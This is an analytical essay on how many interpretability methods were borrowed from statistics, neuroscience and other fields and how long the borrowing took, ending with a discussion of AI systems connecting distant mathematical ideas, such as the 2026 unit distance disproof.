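The distance between the fields probably mattered so little because the team behind the matching pursuit paper already knew the relevant literature. Fel had shown in 2023 that several methods for finding concepts in image models were forms of dictionary learning, and two of his co-authors on the paper, Bahareh Tolooshams and Demba Ba, had worked on sparse coding before.

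Computing power explains how far some of these methods spread better than when they arrived. Influence functions could not have reached a 52-billion-parameter model without EK-FAC and modern hardware. But Koh and Liang got their correlation of 0.86 on a network with 2,616 parameters, which a workstation of the late 1990s could have handled even with the full matrix. In 1993 Babak Hassibi and David Stork were already inverting such matrices to decide which weights to prune. Three years later, Lars Kai Hansen and Jan Larsen used nearly the same approximation as Koh and Liang to estimate how a neural network would change without one of its training examples. They wanted a way to measure how well networks generalise that took less computation, and didn't use it to explain predictions. A fast approximation of the Shapley calculation existed even earlier. In 1960 Shapley and Irwin Mann were sampling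 random orders to measure voting power in the US Electoral College.

The remaining explanation is need, which is the best one but also the easiest to invent after the fact. One test is how soon a borrowed remedy followed the first clear description of a problem. For shrinkage it took two months. David Chanin and colleagues described absorption in September 2024, and the Matryoshka designs came out in December. O'Neill and Klindt published their proof about one-pass encoders in November 2024, seven months before the matching pursuit paper. Paulo and Belrose reported the unstable dictionaries in January 2025, only a month before Fel's team published its remedy, so the two groups had probably noticed the problem separately. Each remedy had been in print for between 2 and 32 years, and someone borrowed it within months of the problem being clearly described. However, these are all problems that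 were solved by borrowing, and there may be others whose solutions exist in another field but haven't been borrowed yet.

Steering vectors don't fit this account. Researchers already wanted to control language models in 2018 and 2019, when several groups used gradients to change activations, which takes more computation than adding a fixed vector. Word-vector arithmetic was by then among the best-known results in NLP, and the smile vectors had shown that such arithmetic also works inside a deep network. Yet three or four years passed before anyone tried simple addition on a transformer, perhaps because it looked too crude to work. Distance, computing power and lack of need don't explain the delay.

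## How many advances were imported and how long they took

Several of the twelve advances have more than one plausible source or first use, so the count depends on a few choices. The table below dates sparse dictionaries from their first use on word vectors, Shapley values from their first use on a neural network in 2004, and similarity measures from SVCCA. For toy models, the source date and lags apply only to the borrowed recovery bound, because the core of that work is native. The transformer circuits framework counts as mixed because it combines a native approach with an expansion into paths that Yihe Dong's team had derived first. Delays and lags are in years.

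| Advance | Category | Source date | Opportunity date | First use | Uptake delay | Raw lag | Adjusted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse dictionaries | Import | 1996 | 1986 or 2013 | 2015 | 3 or 4 | 19 | 19 or 2 |
| Activation patching | Import | 1992 | 1986 or 2017 | 2020 | 2 | 28 | 28 or 3 |
| Causal abstraction | Import | 2019 | 1986 or 2017 | 2021 | Unclear | 2 | 2 |
| Toy models of superposition | Mixed, mainly native | 2006 | 1986 or 2017 | 2022 | 0 | 16 | 16 or 5 |
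| Logit lens | Native | None | 2017 | 2020 | 1 or 2 | None | None |
| Induction heads | Native | None | 2017 | 2021 | 1 | None | None |
| Transformer circuits framework | Mixed | 2021 | 2017 | 2021 | Unclear | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probes | Convergent reinvention | 2001 | 1986 or 2013 | 2015 | 1 | 14 | 14 or 2 |
| Similarity measures | Import | 1936 | 1989 or 2012 | 2017 | 2 | 81 | 28 or 5 |
| Influence functions | Import | 1974 | 1989 or 2012 | 2017 | Unclear | 43 | 28 or 5 |
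| Shapley values | Import | 1953 | 1986 | 2004 | At most 13 | 51 | 18 |
| Steering vectors | Near import | 2013 | 1986 or 2017 | 2022 | 1 | 9 | 9 or 5 |

Where a row has two opportunity dates, the earlier one is when someone could first have tried the method on a network. The later one is when the kind of network or representation that researchers went on to study first appeared, such as word2vec's vectors or the transformer.

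### The share of imports

Six of the twelve advances count as imports under a strict rule, which requires that an advance's authors documented the borrowing and that the source lay outside machine learning: sparse dictionaries, activation patching, causal abstraction, similarity measures, influence functions and Shapley values. Under a loose rule that also includes near imports, mixed cases and reinventions, ten count, all except the logit lens and induction heads.

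The strict share, 50%, estimates how often researchers borrowed from other fields. The loose share, 83%, includes linear probes, which most of the first groups to use them apparently didn't borrow from anyone. It is closer to an estimate of how often at least part of an advance had already been published elsewhere, whether or not anyone in interpretability had read it. The loose share is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know how much a very well-read researcher could have found in published work, though it overstates the amount, because in the mixed cases only part of the advance was already published.

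Twelve cases can't pin down either share. A standard 95% interval for a share $p$ of $n$ cases, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

For six of twelve this comes to $(0.660 \pm 0.325)/1.320$, or 25% to 75%. For ten of twelve it is 55% to 95%.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the formula assumes that the cases are independent random draws from a large pool, and they are neither independent nor random. Overlapping teams at Anthropic produced the toy models, the induction heads and the transformer circuits framework, so three of the four advances with a native core come from one group of colleagues. Counting the three as a single case would raise the strict share to six of ten. The native count might depend more on a hiring decision made in 2021 than on how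 science generally works.

### The lags

The raw lags for the six strict imports range from 2 to 81 years, with a median of 35.5. With the later opportunity dates, the adjusted lags range from 2 to 18 years and the median is 4, which is 89% lower than the raw median. With the earlier dates, they range from 2 to 28 years and the median is 23.5, about a third lower than the raw median.

The right choice between the earlier and later dates probably differs from row to row. The earlier dates seem fair for similarity measures and influence functions, because researchers were comparing small networks by their internal distances in 2000, and Hansen and Larsen were estimating the effect of leaving out a training example in 1996. The later dates suit sparse dictionaries and activation patching better, because there is much less sign that anyone in the 1990s wanted to split a network's activations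 into thousands of features or trace an effect through one neuron. With these dates, the median import time is 10.5 years.

The raw lags also depend on which publication counts as the source. Barez and colleagues trace the idea that brains use sparse codes to a 1961 paper by the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, which would lengthen the lag for sparse dictionaries from 19 years to 54. Koh and Liang cited Cook and Weisberg's work from 1980, which would shorten the lag for influence functions from 43 years to 37. The median raw lag is 48.5 years using the dates that give the longest defensible lag for every row, and 18.5 years using those that give the shortest. The adjusted median, which uses the later opportunity dates, only varies between 4 and 4.5 years.

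That stability is only limited reassurance, because for five of the six strict imports the source is older than the opportunity date, so the source date doesn't affect the calculation. If Hotelling had published canonical correlation in 1836 or 1996, its adjusted lag would still be five years. The adjusted lag therefore measures how soon somebody applied an idea to a new kind of network after that network appeared, not how long an old idea takes to cross between fields.

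The native advances support this reading. The logit lens came three years after the transformer and induction heads came four years after it. Imports applied to transformers took about as long.

Calculating lags automatically from citation dates can also give badly wrong results. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites Shapley's work in a 1997 reprint and pairs it with SHAP, published in 2017. Subtracting those dates gives a lag of 20 years, but Shapley's paper actually came out 64 years before SHAP, and SHAP wasn't the first use of his work.

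### Changing the labels

Two of the labels could easily be wrong, and correcting them would raise the strict share. If the method in the first probing papers came from brain decoding without acknowledgment, linear probes would count as an import and the strict share would be seven of twelve.

Toy models are the other doubtful case, but the mixed label still fits them better than the imported one. Elhage and colleagues listed four differences between their model and compressed sensing, and consulted experts in that field after they had results to discuss. The best evidence for an import comes from Anthropic, the company that built the toy models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a version of its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet's features, closely connects superposition to compressed sensing and frame theory and calls it "arguably just taking these ideas seriously in the context of neural representations".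 That passage describes how the ideas relate, and it was written well after the experiment.

Causal abstraction could be reclassified in the other direction. Its theory comes from the study of causation, but Beckers and Halpern presented it at a general AI conference, so drawing the boundary around AI instead of machine learning would make it a near import. The strict share would then be five of twelve.

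### Counting the autoencoder variants separately

The table combines all the changes to sparse dictionaries in one row. Barez and colleagues describe five designs for sparse autoencoders. Besides the original, these are the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs, which are near imports, and Batch TopK, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. Batch TopK keeps the $Bk$ highest scores across a batch of $B$ inputs, rather than the $k$ highest for each input. With two inputs and $k = 2$, a simple input might get one feature and a complicated one three. Batch TopK modifies an interpretability tool and has no known outside source, so it counts as native for now.

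Adding the four later designs as rows lowers the strict share to six of sixteen and leaves the loose share almost unchanged, at thirteen of sixteen. Also adding the Matryoshka, matching pursuit and archetypal designs makes the strict share eight of nineteen and the loose share sixteen of nineteen. The strict share falls because people who improve an existing machine-learning tool tend to look for parts in machine learning first.

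### Weighting by importance

There is no agreed measure of how important each advance is. If any one advance counted three times as much as each of the others, the strict share would be between 43% and 57%.

A more systematic way to weight the advances is to use the categories in recent surveys. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six kinds of method for finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour and three for changing those parts. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments, sorts 32 methods into eleven families. Barez and colleagues' survey and *Unboxing the Black Box* bring the number of lists to four. An advance gets one point for each list that has a main heading for it or for a family that plainly includes it. Circuit discovery counts as the transformer circuits framework. Sparse dictionaries,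 activation patching, the logit lens, linear probes and the circuits framework get four points each, while causal abstraction and similarity measures get none. Imports have 11 of the 28 points (39%) when counted strictly and 82% when counted loosely.

The four lists aren't fully independent. All six headings that Zhang and colleagues use for finding responsible parts reappear as families in *Mechanist*, which came out seven months later.

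Weighting the advances by number of papers would make the strict share much less stable. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 337 papers on what language models know about syntax, and 147 of them use probes. Suppose linear probes had 44% of the weight, as in that literature, and the other eleven advances shared the rest equally. The strict share would be 31% if probes are a reinvention and 74% if they are an import, so it would depend mostly on whether a few researchers in 2015 were thinking of brain scans. This is an extreme case, because research on syntax relies on probes more than most of the field does.

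### A second list

The twelve advances are the famous ones, so a list made for another purpose is a useful check. *Unboxing the Black Box*, a review from November 2025, groups mechanistic methods under eight headings.

| Method | Category | Strict import? | Counts under the loose rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Convergent reinvention | No | Yes |
| Lenses | Native | No | No |
| Activation patching | Import | Yes | Yes |
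| Attribution patching | Convergent reinvention | No | Yes |
| Path patching | Import or reinvention | No | Yes |
| Ablation | Differs by first use | No | Yes |
| Models built to be monosemantic | Native | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | Import | Yes | Yes |

Path patching lets the effect of a patched component spread along only one chosen route, so it can show, for example, that one attention head matters because of what it sends to another. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022, in their study of how GPT-2 completes sentences about Mary and John. Pearl's 2001 paper had already defined the effect that travels along a restricted set of paths, and patching itself had come from that literature. Without evidence that Wang's team got this idea from Pearl, path patching counts as an import only under the loose rule.

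The other new entry is monosemantic models, which are built so that each neuron has one meaning. The idea is closest to an older goal in machine learning, the disentangled representation, in which each dimension of an image-generating model might control one property, such as rotation or lighting. Elhage and colleagues discuss that work but say that other examples mainly motivated their own. The label "native" is therefore provisional, and changing it to "near import" would raise the loose share to seven of eight.

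On the current count, the loose share remains high at six of eight, but the strict share drops to two of eight. The strict share is also low in the other two lists. Only three of the eleven families in *Mechanist* (feature dictionaries, causal attribution and SHAP) and one of Zhang and colleagues' nine methods are clearly outside imports, though nobody has carefully traced the origins of some of the rest.

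Most of the drop comes from how reviewers define the field. Reviews of mechanistic methods largely leave out influence functions and Shapley values, two of the clearest imports. Sharkey and colleagues assign both to an earlier thread of interpretability, which studied how a model's decisions depend on its inputs and training data. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic method to examine a model's internals and support causal claims. They still include influence functions as a complement, but discuss SHAP only briefly. Without these two rows, the original table has four strict imports out of ten. The share of advances that came from outside AI should therefore be lower for mechanistic interpretability than for interpretability as a whole.

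The number of imports depends on how each method's origin is classified. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes both patching and ablation as derived from causal inference. Accepting this for all three kinds of patching and for ablation, and adding sparse autoencoders, would make five of the eight methods imports. But ablation can't have originated in causal inference this way, because Mozer and Smolensky were removing units from networks in 1988, four years before Robins and Greenland published the quantity that patching measures. Reviewers often explain a method by the theory that now makes the best sense of it, and readers can mistake that explanation for the method's history.

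| Version of the count | Strict share (95% interval) | Loose share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve advances | 50% (25–75%) | 83% (55–95%) |
| Linear probes relabelled as an import | 58% (32–81%) | 83% (55–95%) |
| Four autoencoder designs added | 38% (18–61%) | 81% (57–93%) |
| Seven autoencoder designs added | 42% (23–64%) | 84% (62–95%) |
| Influence functions and Shapley values removed | 40% (17–69%) | 80% (49–94%) |
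| The eight headings | 25% (7–59%) | 75% (41–93%) |

All the intervals overlap. Across the versions, the loose share ranges from 75% to 84%, and the strict share from 25% to 58%, mostly below the original 50%.

### What the sample can't show

The table includes only ideas that were eventually imported, so its median lags understate how long a useful idea typically goes unused. It leaves out useful ideas that nobody has imported yet, whose lags are still growing, and it doesn't show how many there are. Klindt and colleagues list a sample of the many algorithms for sparse coding, and interpretability researchers have tried only a few of them. Matching pursuit was published in 1993, but any tally made before mid-2025 would have left it out.

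Adjusted lags counted from the transformer's appearance in 2017 also cannot exceed nine years by 2026. If imports arrived at a steady rate over that period, their median lag would be 4.5 years, close to the observed 4, even if researchers were not quick to import ideas.

A rough way to correct for this is to compare each lag with the longest one possible by 2026. With the later opportunity dates, sparse dictionaries took 2 of a possible 13 years, activation patching 3 of 9, causal abstraction 2 of 7, similarity measures and influence functions 5 of 14 each, and Shapley values 18 of 40. All six were imported in the first half of the time available. If each import were equally likely to happen at any point in that time, this would occur once in 64 times. It could mean that useful ideas tend to be imported early. But it could equally be because an import from 2025 hasn't had time to become one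 of the best-known advances in the field.

People have had less time to find precursors to recent native work. Ivanitskiy and colleagues were still working out how superposition relates to frame theory four years after the toy models appeared, and researchers matched induction heads to psychologists' model of memory only after three years. A newly found precursor can turn a native advance into a reinvention, which mainly affects the loose share. The strict rule requires evidence that the authors borrowed the idea, and that evidence usually appears in the first paper or not at all. The strict share should therefore change little as the field ages, unless someone's notes or recollections reveal an uncredited source.

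Choosing advances by fame could bias the count in either direction. It leaves out imports that researchers tried and then mostly abandoned. Barez and colleagues compare sparse autoencoders with principal component analysis, independent component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation. Those three methods all existed before anyone used them to interpret a transformer, but none has a row in the table. Choosing by fame also leaves out small native tricks that people use every week without naming them. *The Grammar of Transformers* gives an idea of how much work exists beyond the famous methods. It tried to combine the results of 140 mechanistic papers, but once the papers were sorted by method and by grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too varied to compare.

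### What the imports have in common

Each of the six strict imports brought in a calculation that doesn't depend on where the numbers come from. Canonical correlation needs two tables with matching rows, which can hold exam results or activations. Mediation analysis needs a cause, an outcome and something in between, which can be aspirin or a neuron. The two native advances depend on the transformer's parts, which no older field had to study.

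The import share therefore depends on how many of a list's entries are findings rather than methods. Induction heads and the geometry of superposition are findings about networks, and neither could have been imported complete from another field. Of the other ten rows, which are methods or frameworks, six are strict imports. But the eight headings of the second list are all methods, and a smaller share of them are strict imports, so this distinction doesn't fully explain the import share.

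People from the source field often helped with the import, as Olshausen did with sparse dictionaries, Daniel Nevo with mediation analysis and Thomas Icard with causal abstraction. The statistical and game-theoretic imports seem to have required only that someone read the original work, perhaps because anyone with a technical degree can follow the formulas.

The imports also tend to be older. Four of the five advances first used before 2020 are strict imports, compared with two of the seven since then. Interpretability researchers may have borrowed their basic tools first and developed their own later. But the pattern could easily be luck, because if the six imports were scattered at random among the twelve dates, at least four would land among the first five about 12% of the time.

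Some imports remained single tools, while others, such as mediation analysis, changed how researchers describe the whole field. A March 2026 review by Mueller and colleagues in *Computational Linguistics* organises the history of interpretability by the kind of mediator each study examined. Counting mediation analysis as one row of twelve gives it the same weight as canonical correlation, which has had no such influence.

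Researchers also kept different amounts of what they borrowed. They adopted Shapley values and influence functions largely intact, but they took sparse dictionaries without the search for the best coefficients and patching without the warnings about interactions. Other researchers added these back years later.

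## How the lags compare with other sciences, and what AI systems might change

The lags in interpretability are hard to judge on their own, because old ideas may take just as long to reach other fields. Most of the large studies that could provide a comparison measure citations rather than first uses, but they still give some idea of how much longer an idea takes to reach another field than to spread within its own.

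### Citing across a boundary

*Measurement and evaluation of interdisciplinary research and knowledge transfer* (Rinia, 2007) reprints a 2001 study by Rinia and four colleagues in the Netherlands. They took more than 11 million references from papers published in 1998, sorted the journals into fifteen broad disciplines, and compared the ages of references within a discipline with the ages of references to other disciplines. References within the discipline were clearly younger in eight disciplines, hardly different in age in four, and older in three.

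| Discipline | References to other disciplines | Average age, own discipline | Average age, other disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic life sciences | 32% | 7.1 years | 7.8 years |
| Clinical life sciences | 33% | 7.6 years | 7.1 years |
| Chemistry | 34% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| Mathematics | 34% | 10.1 years | 8.8 years |

These averages depend partly on how fast each literature goes out of date. When clinical researchers cite other disciplines, they mainly cite the basic life sciences, and those references average 7.1 years old. Basic life scientists' references to their own discipline have the same average age, so clinical researchers seem to pick up basic research with no delay.

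It is fairer to compare how a field's own scientists and outsiders cite the same literature. When physicists cited physics, 29% of the citations went to work from the latest three years, compared with 25% when other scientists cited it. For mathematics, the figures were 25% for mathematicians and 31% for other scientists. Rinia's team couldn't explain this exception. One possible reason is that mathematicians keep citing old theorems, which don't go out of date.

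Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed citation impact of interdisciplinary research*, measured how long 16.5 million articles published between 1970 and 2007 took to reach their peak year of citations. They scored how widely each article draws on other fields with

$$\sum_{i \ne j} D_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j ,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of its references in field $i$ and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two fields. An article with half its references in each of two distant fields ($D = 0.8$) scores $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. If the fields are close ($D = 0.2$), it scores 0.1. The lowest-scoring 5% of articles took 7.1 years on average to reach their peak, and the highest-scoring 5% took 8.6 years. The delay also appeared among articles in prestigious journals, and team size explained only part of it.

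Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, compared about 650,000 articles from 2001 with others in the same journals. Articles that drew on more varied or more distant fields got fewer citations in their first three years but more over thirteen years. Counting only the first three years would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that distant sources make a paper less influential.

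When these studies find a delay, it is typically no more than a year or two. Recent sparse autoencoder designs fit this pattern, with ideas from outside machine learning arriving only a few months after ideas from inside it.

### Papers that science ignored for decades

Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched 22 million papers for "sleeping beauties", which attract little notice for years and then suddenly become popular. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year, $t_m$, and add up how far the paper falls short of the line:

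$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1,\, c_t)} .$$

Here $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ and $\ell_t$ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper gets no citations for four years and then eight in the fifth. The line runs 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, so $B = 0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 0 = 12$. A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line has $B = 0$.

The scores vary continuously, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The fifteen papers with the highest scores waited between 46 and 101 years, with a median of 67. Canonical correlation's 81 years to reach deep networks falls within that range, but these papers are extreme cases from a very large pool and aren't a fair comparison for a typical import. Other fields were also important to the late success of sleeping beauties. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from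 outside the paper's own field.

Some of these delays are shorter if counted from when the idea could first have been useful. In 1958 William Hummers and Richard Offeman described a way to make graphite oxide. By Ke and colleagues' measure, citations to the 1958 paper began to rise sharply in 2007, 49 years later. But physicists did not isolate graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, until 2004. Graphite oxide then became a common starting material for making similar sheets. Counted from 2004, the delay is three years.

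The list also includes Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, which people began to cite much more often in 2002. But the technique was already standard in statistics by 1991, when Elman used it on a neural network, so the 2002 date is weak evidence of when people began to use Pearson's idea.

Adoption lag and citation age are different quantities. An adoption lag is the time before somebody first uses a particular idea in a new field, while the average age of references covers everything that scientists cite, including routine background. Suppose a team in 2020 imports an idea published in 1992, and the next 99 papers to use it cite only that team. The adoption lag is 28 years, but only one of the 100 references is an old one to another field, and the other 99 are recent ones within the field. Something like this happened with activation patching, which most people learned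 from other interpretability researchers.

Rinia's study would also have missed the longest lags, because it left out references more than about 33 years old. The time to a citation peak depends on when many people become interested, so it is closer to an uptake delay than to an import lag. The delay in citations can therefore be small even if some ideas take decades to cross between fields.

*Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* reports that a paper's chance of revival falls rapidly the longer it has gone almost uncited. Similarly, all six strict imports in interpretability came in the first half of the time available. In both cases, the most useful ideas may be picked up first, so the ones still waiting are less useful on average.

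### Recombination in patents

Patents provide a longer record of how often inventors combine existing ideas. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. The Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and the researchers treated these codes as building blocks. They found that the balance between patents that refine an existing combination and patents that introduce a new one stayed constant, but that the creation of new building blocks has slowed considerably.

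If most inventions combine existing technologies, it is less surprising that ten of the twelve interpretability advances had at least a partial precedent. But the patent record isn't comparable to the stricter count of imports from outside machine learning, because two codes can come from the same industry. The slowdown may also be partly due to how the Patent Office draws up its codes.

### What wide reading could save

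Language models are trained on a far wider range of text than any person reads. A researcher who studies neural networks may never open the 1936 statistics journal that introduced canonical correlation, but the method probably appears many times in a model's training data. If ideas arrive late because people don't know about them, AI systems should be able to shorten the lags.

AI systems could shorten only the adjusted lag, because nobody could have compared the layers of a deep image classifier in 1950. Canonical correlation took 81 years to reach interpretability, and even a perfect reader could have saved only 5 to 28 of them, depending on which networks one counts from. AI systems might also build new kinds of network sooner, which would create opportunities earlier but wouldn't make old ideas move between fields any faster.

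To import a method, somebody has to know it, notice that it fits a problem in the new field, and check that it works there. Wide reading helps most directly with the first step, but interpretability researchers often already knew the method. Word-vector arithmetic was famous among the people who wanted to control language models, but it took three or four years for anyone to add a steering vector to a transformer.

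Ignorance does seem to have mattered for activation patching, whose later users overlooked the epidemiologists' warning about interactions. They could have learned of it by asking a model trained on Robins and Greenland's work whether the direction of patching mattered.

AI systems may save less time once researchers have described a problem clearly. Researchers borrowed remedies for several faults of the sparse autoencoder within two to seven months of the first clear description of each fault. An AI system that read the literature faster could have saved at most those months, unless it also helped researchers see the problem sooner.

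### Testing whether models can suggest combinations

Sternlicht and Hope (2025) built *CHIMERA*, a database that helps test whether models can identify ideas that fit together. They trained a language model to find abstracts in which researchers say they combined ideas, then ran it on AI papers from 2019 to 2024. It found 28,164 blends and inspirations. A blend joins several concepts into one method. An inspiration carries an idea from one place to another, as when a robotics paper bases its method for exploring unknown territory on how dogs herd sheep.

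Only 9.6% of the blends crossed between disciplines, compared with 54.1% of the inspirations. An inspiration is the closer equivalent of an import, but the 54.1% is not directly comparable with the 50% of interpretability advances that are strict imports, because the database includes weaker connections. Its entries rely on researchers' own accounts of where their ideas came from, and an abstract may mention sheepdogs although the method owes little to them. Some entries are also wrong; another language model judged about 81% of a sample of 2,000 correct.

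Sternlicht and Hope then hid half of each combination and tested whether search models could find it from the problem and the other half. They trained the models on older papers and tested them on newer ones. Before training, the hidden half had a median rank of 1,305 in the best model's list of candidates. After training, its median rank was 194, and it was in the top ten 18% of the time.

That result is not necessarily poor, because many problems have several good answers. So five researchers ranked suggestions for 100 problems by how well the suggestions inspired interesting ideas. They rated the system's suggestions about as highly as the sources that the real papers had used, and higher than suggestions from GPT-4o. This is encouraging evidence about noticing, and it comes from models that are now far out of date. But nobody had tried the suggestions.

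Trying an idea out can change how researchers rate it. In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford found that NLP researchers judged a language model's ideas to be more novel than experts' ideas. In a follow-up the next year, 43 researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, spending more than 100 hours on each. Scores then fell further for the model's ideas than for the experts'. The model is old by now, but the result shows why a promising suggestion shouldn't count as an import until somebody has checked it.

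### The unit distance disproof

Mathematics has provided much stronger evidence since then. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He showed that a grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture by finding arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ and infinitely many $n$. According to The Decoder, Will Sawin puts the gain at roughly one percent more pairs each time the number of points doubles. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, simplified the proof and commented on it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

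Erdős's grid works because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For instance,

$$65 = 1^2 + 8^2 = 4^2 + 7^2 ,$$

so a circle of radius $\sqrt{65}$ around a grid point passes through 16 other grid points. If one shrinks the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{65}$, all 16 are exactly one unit away. Number theorists write the grid point $(a, b)$ as the number $a + bi$, where $i$ is the square root of −1. These numbers factor into primes much as whole numbers do, and the factors determine how many points lie on each circle.

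The model replaced this number system with larger ones, called number fields. It kept the size of the region fixed and moved through a sequence of number fields of increasing degree, which roughly means more and more dimensions, then projected the points down to the plane. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's construction is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. The model's approach works only if the fields grow without their points becoming too spread out. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had proved in 1964 that suitable sequences exist.

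OpenAI says that algebraic number theorists knew these ideas well, but that applying them to plane geometry was a great surprise. The geometric problem dates from 1946 and the theorem from 1964, so the raw and adjusted lags are both 62 years. The proof also uses an argument similar to one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007, and the lag from that date is 19 years. Both figures are well above the typical adjusted lag in interpretability, so this looks like a delay that an AI system with broad knowledge of the literature could end.

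But the model needed more than knowledge. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians, lists four things a person would have needed to find the proof, and only the last is about knowledge. They would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, think it worthwhile to explore other number fields, and know enough about those fields to recognise that existing theory would complete the proof.

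Sawin explains that the obvious generalisation gives Erdős's original bound for every fixed number field, so it offers no hint that changing the field could help. Jacob Tsimerman came close when he briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields. He had the knowledge and saw that letting the degree grow might work, but checking it seemed like too much work because such constructions are intimidating, take a lot of time and often fail. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can keep working on such difficult problems without getting overwhelmed.

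Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the mathematicians who studied the proof would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one together. But nobody had a reason to assemble them before the model produced its result. On this view, the model saved people from having to decide in advance which experts should work together on which problem.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second system, a group of agents based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that later worked on the problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the agents passed along partial results and failed attempts, and they independently arrived at the main structure of OpenAI's solution. The researchers chose the problem knowing that it had a solution, so the experiment is better evidence of whether models can make such a connection than of how often they would.

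The disproof also makes it harder to distinguish an import from a reinvention. Wood notes that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. Readers would assume that a person who left out those citations hadn't known the work, but the model had in some sense read all of it. Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thinks the model's written reasoning probably shows that it used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. If companies publish such reasoning, it could be better evidence of borrowing than a list of references.

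### Hundreds of problems at once

Wood also pointed out that one success doesn't show how often AI systems fail. A larger release in October 2026 gives some indication of this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. A typical result took about three hours of the computing power behind ordinary ChatGPT Pro, so the model could try many unlikely approaches.

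At least one of the most important results combined existing methods. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its paper introduces a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) but describes the contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Both the problem and the result belong to number theory, so the proof recombined methods without importing any from a distant field. The next month, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

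In May, Timothy Gowers was relieved to learn that the unit distance result was a disproof. He could imagine a model stumbling on a counterexample after trying many things, whereas a proof seemed more likely to need a major new idea. He also bet that progress would continue, and it did. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December. Only 78 of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release (21%) were counterexamples.

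That low share counts against the idea that AI systems mainly search for exceptions, but it doesn't show where their methods came from. The unit distance disproof was a counterexample that depended on a distant field, while a general proof can use only methods from its own field. Somebody would have to trace the sources of each result to find out how often the models crossed between fields. That will be difficult because, according to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

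Results from mathematics may also overstate how well AI systems would import methods into interpretability. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and 42% of the October results came with a complete formal proof. Interpretability has no such test. Four years after Conjecture's first report, researchers still disagree about whether the directions that sparse autoencoders find are the model's own features. An AI system could suggest a hundred old methods in an hour, but people could then need years to find out which ones are useful.

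### New objects and AI experimenters

Some advances, such as the discovery of induction heads, couldn't have come from reading older literature. If progress depends mainly on studying new objects closely, knowing every other field helps less.

But AI systems can study new objects too. Interpretability suits them unusually well, because its experiments run on computers and a toy model of superposition needs very little computing power. An agent can train the network, change its weights and measure the result without waiting for anyone to prepare a laboratory. The system described in *Mechanist* already runs interpretability experiments. The reasoning behind the unit distance disproof also suggests that AI systems can explore. Arul Shankar, who read it, says the model moved quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one.

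So far there is much better evidence of AI systems importing ideas in mathematics than in interpretability. None of the imports into interpretability described earlier is known to have started with an AI system's suggestion, though researchers who got an idea that way may not have mentioned it. There is also little evidence about whether AI agents can choose what to study. An agent could now quickly repeat the analysis that revealed induction heads if someone asked for it, but it is less clear how often an agent would think to remove the feed-forward layers first. Gowers expects AI systems to become good at asking interesting questions soon.
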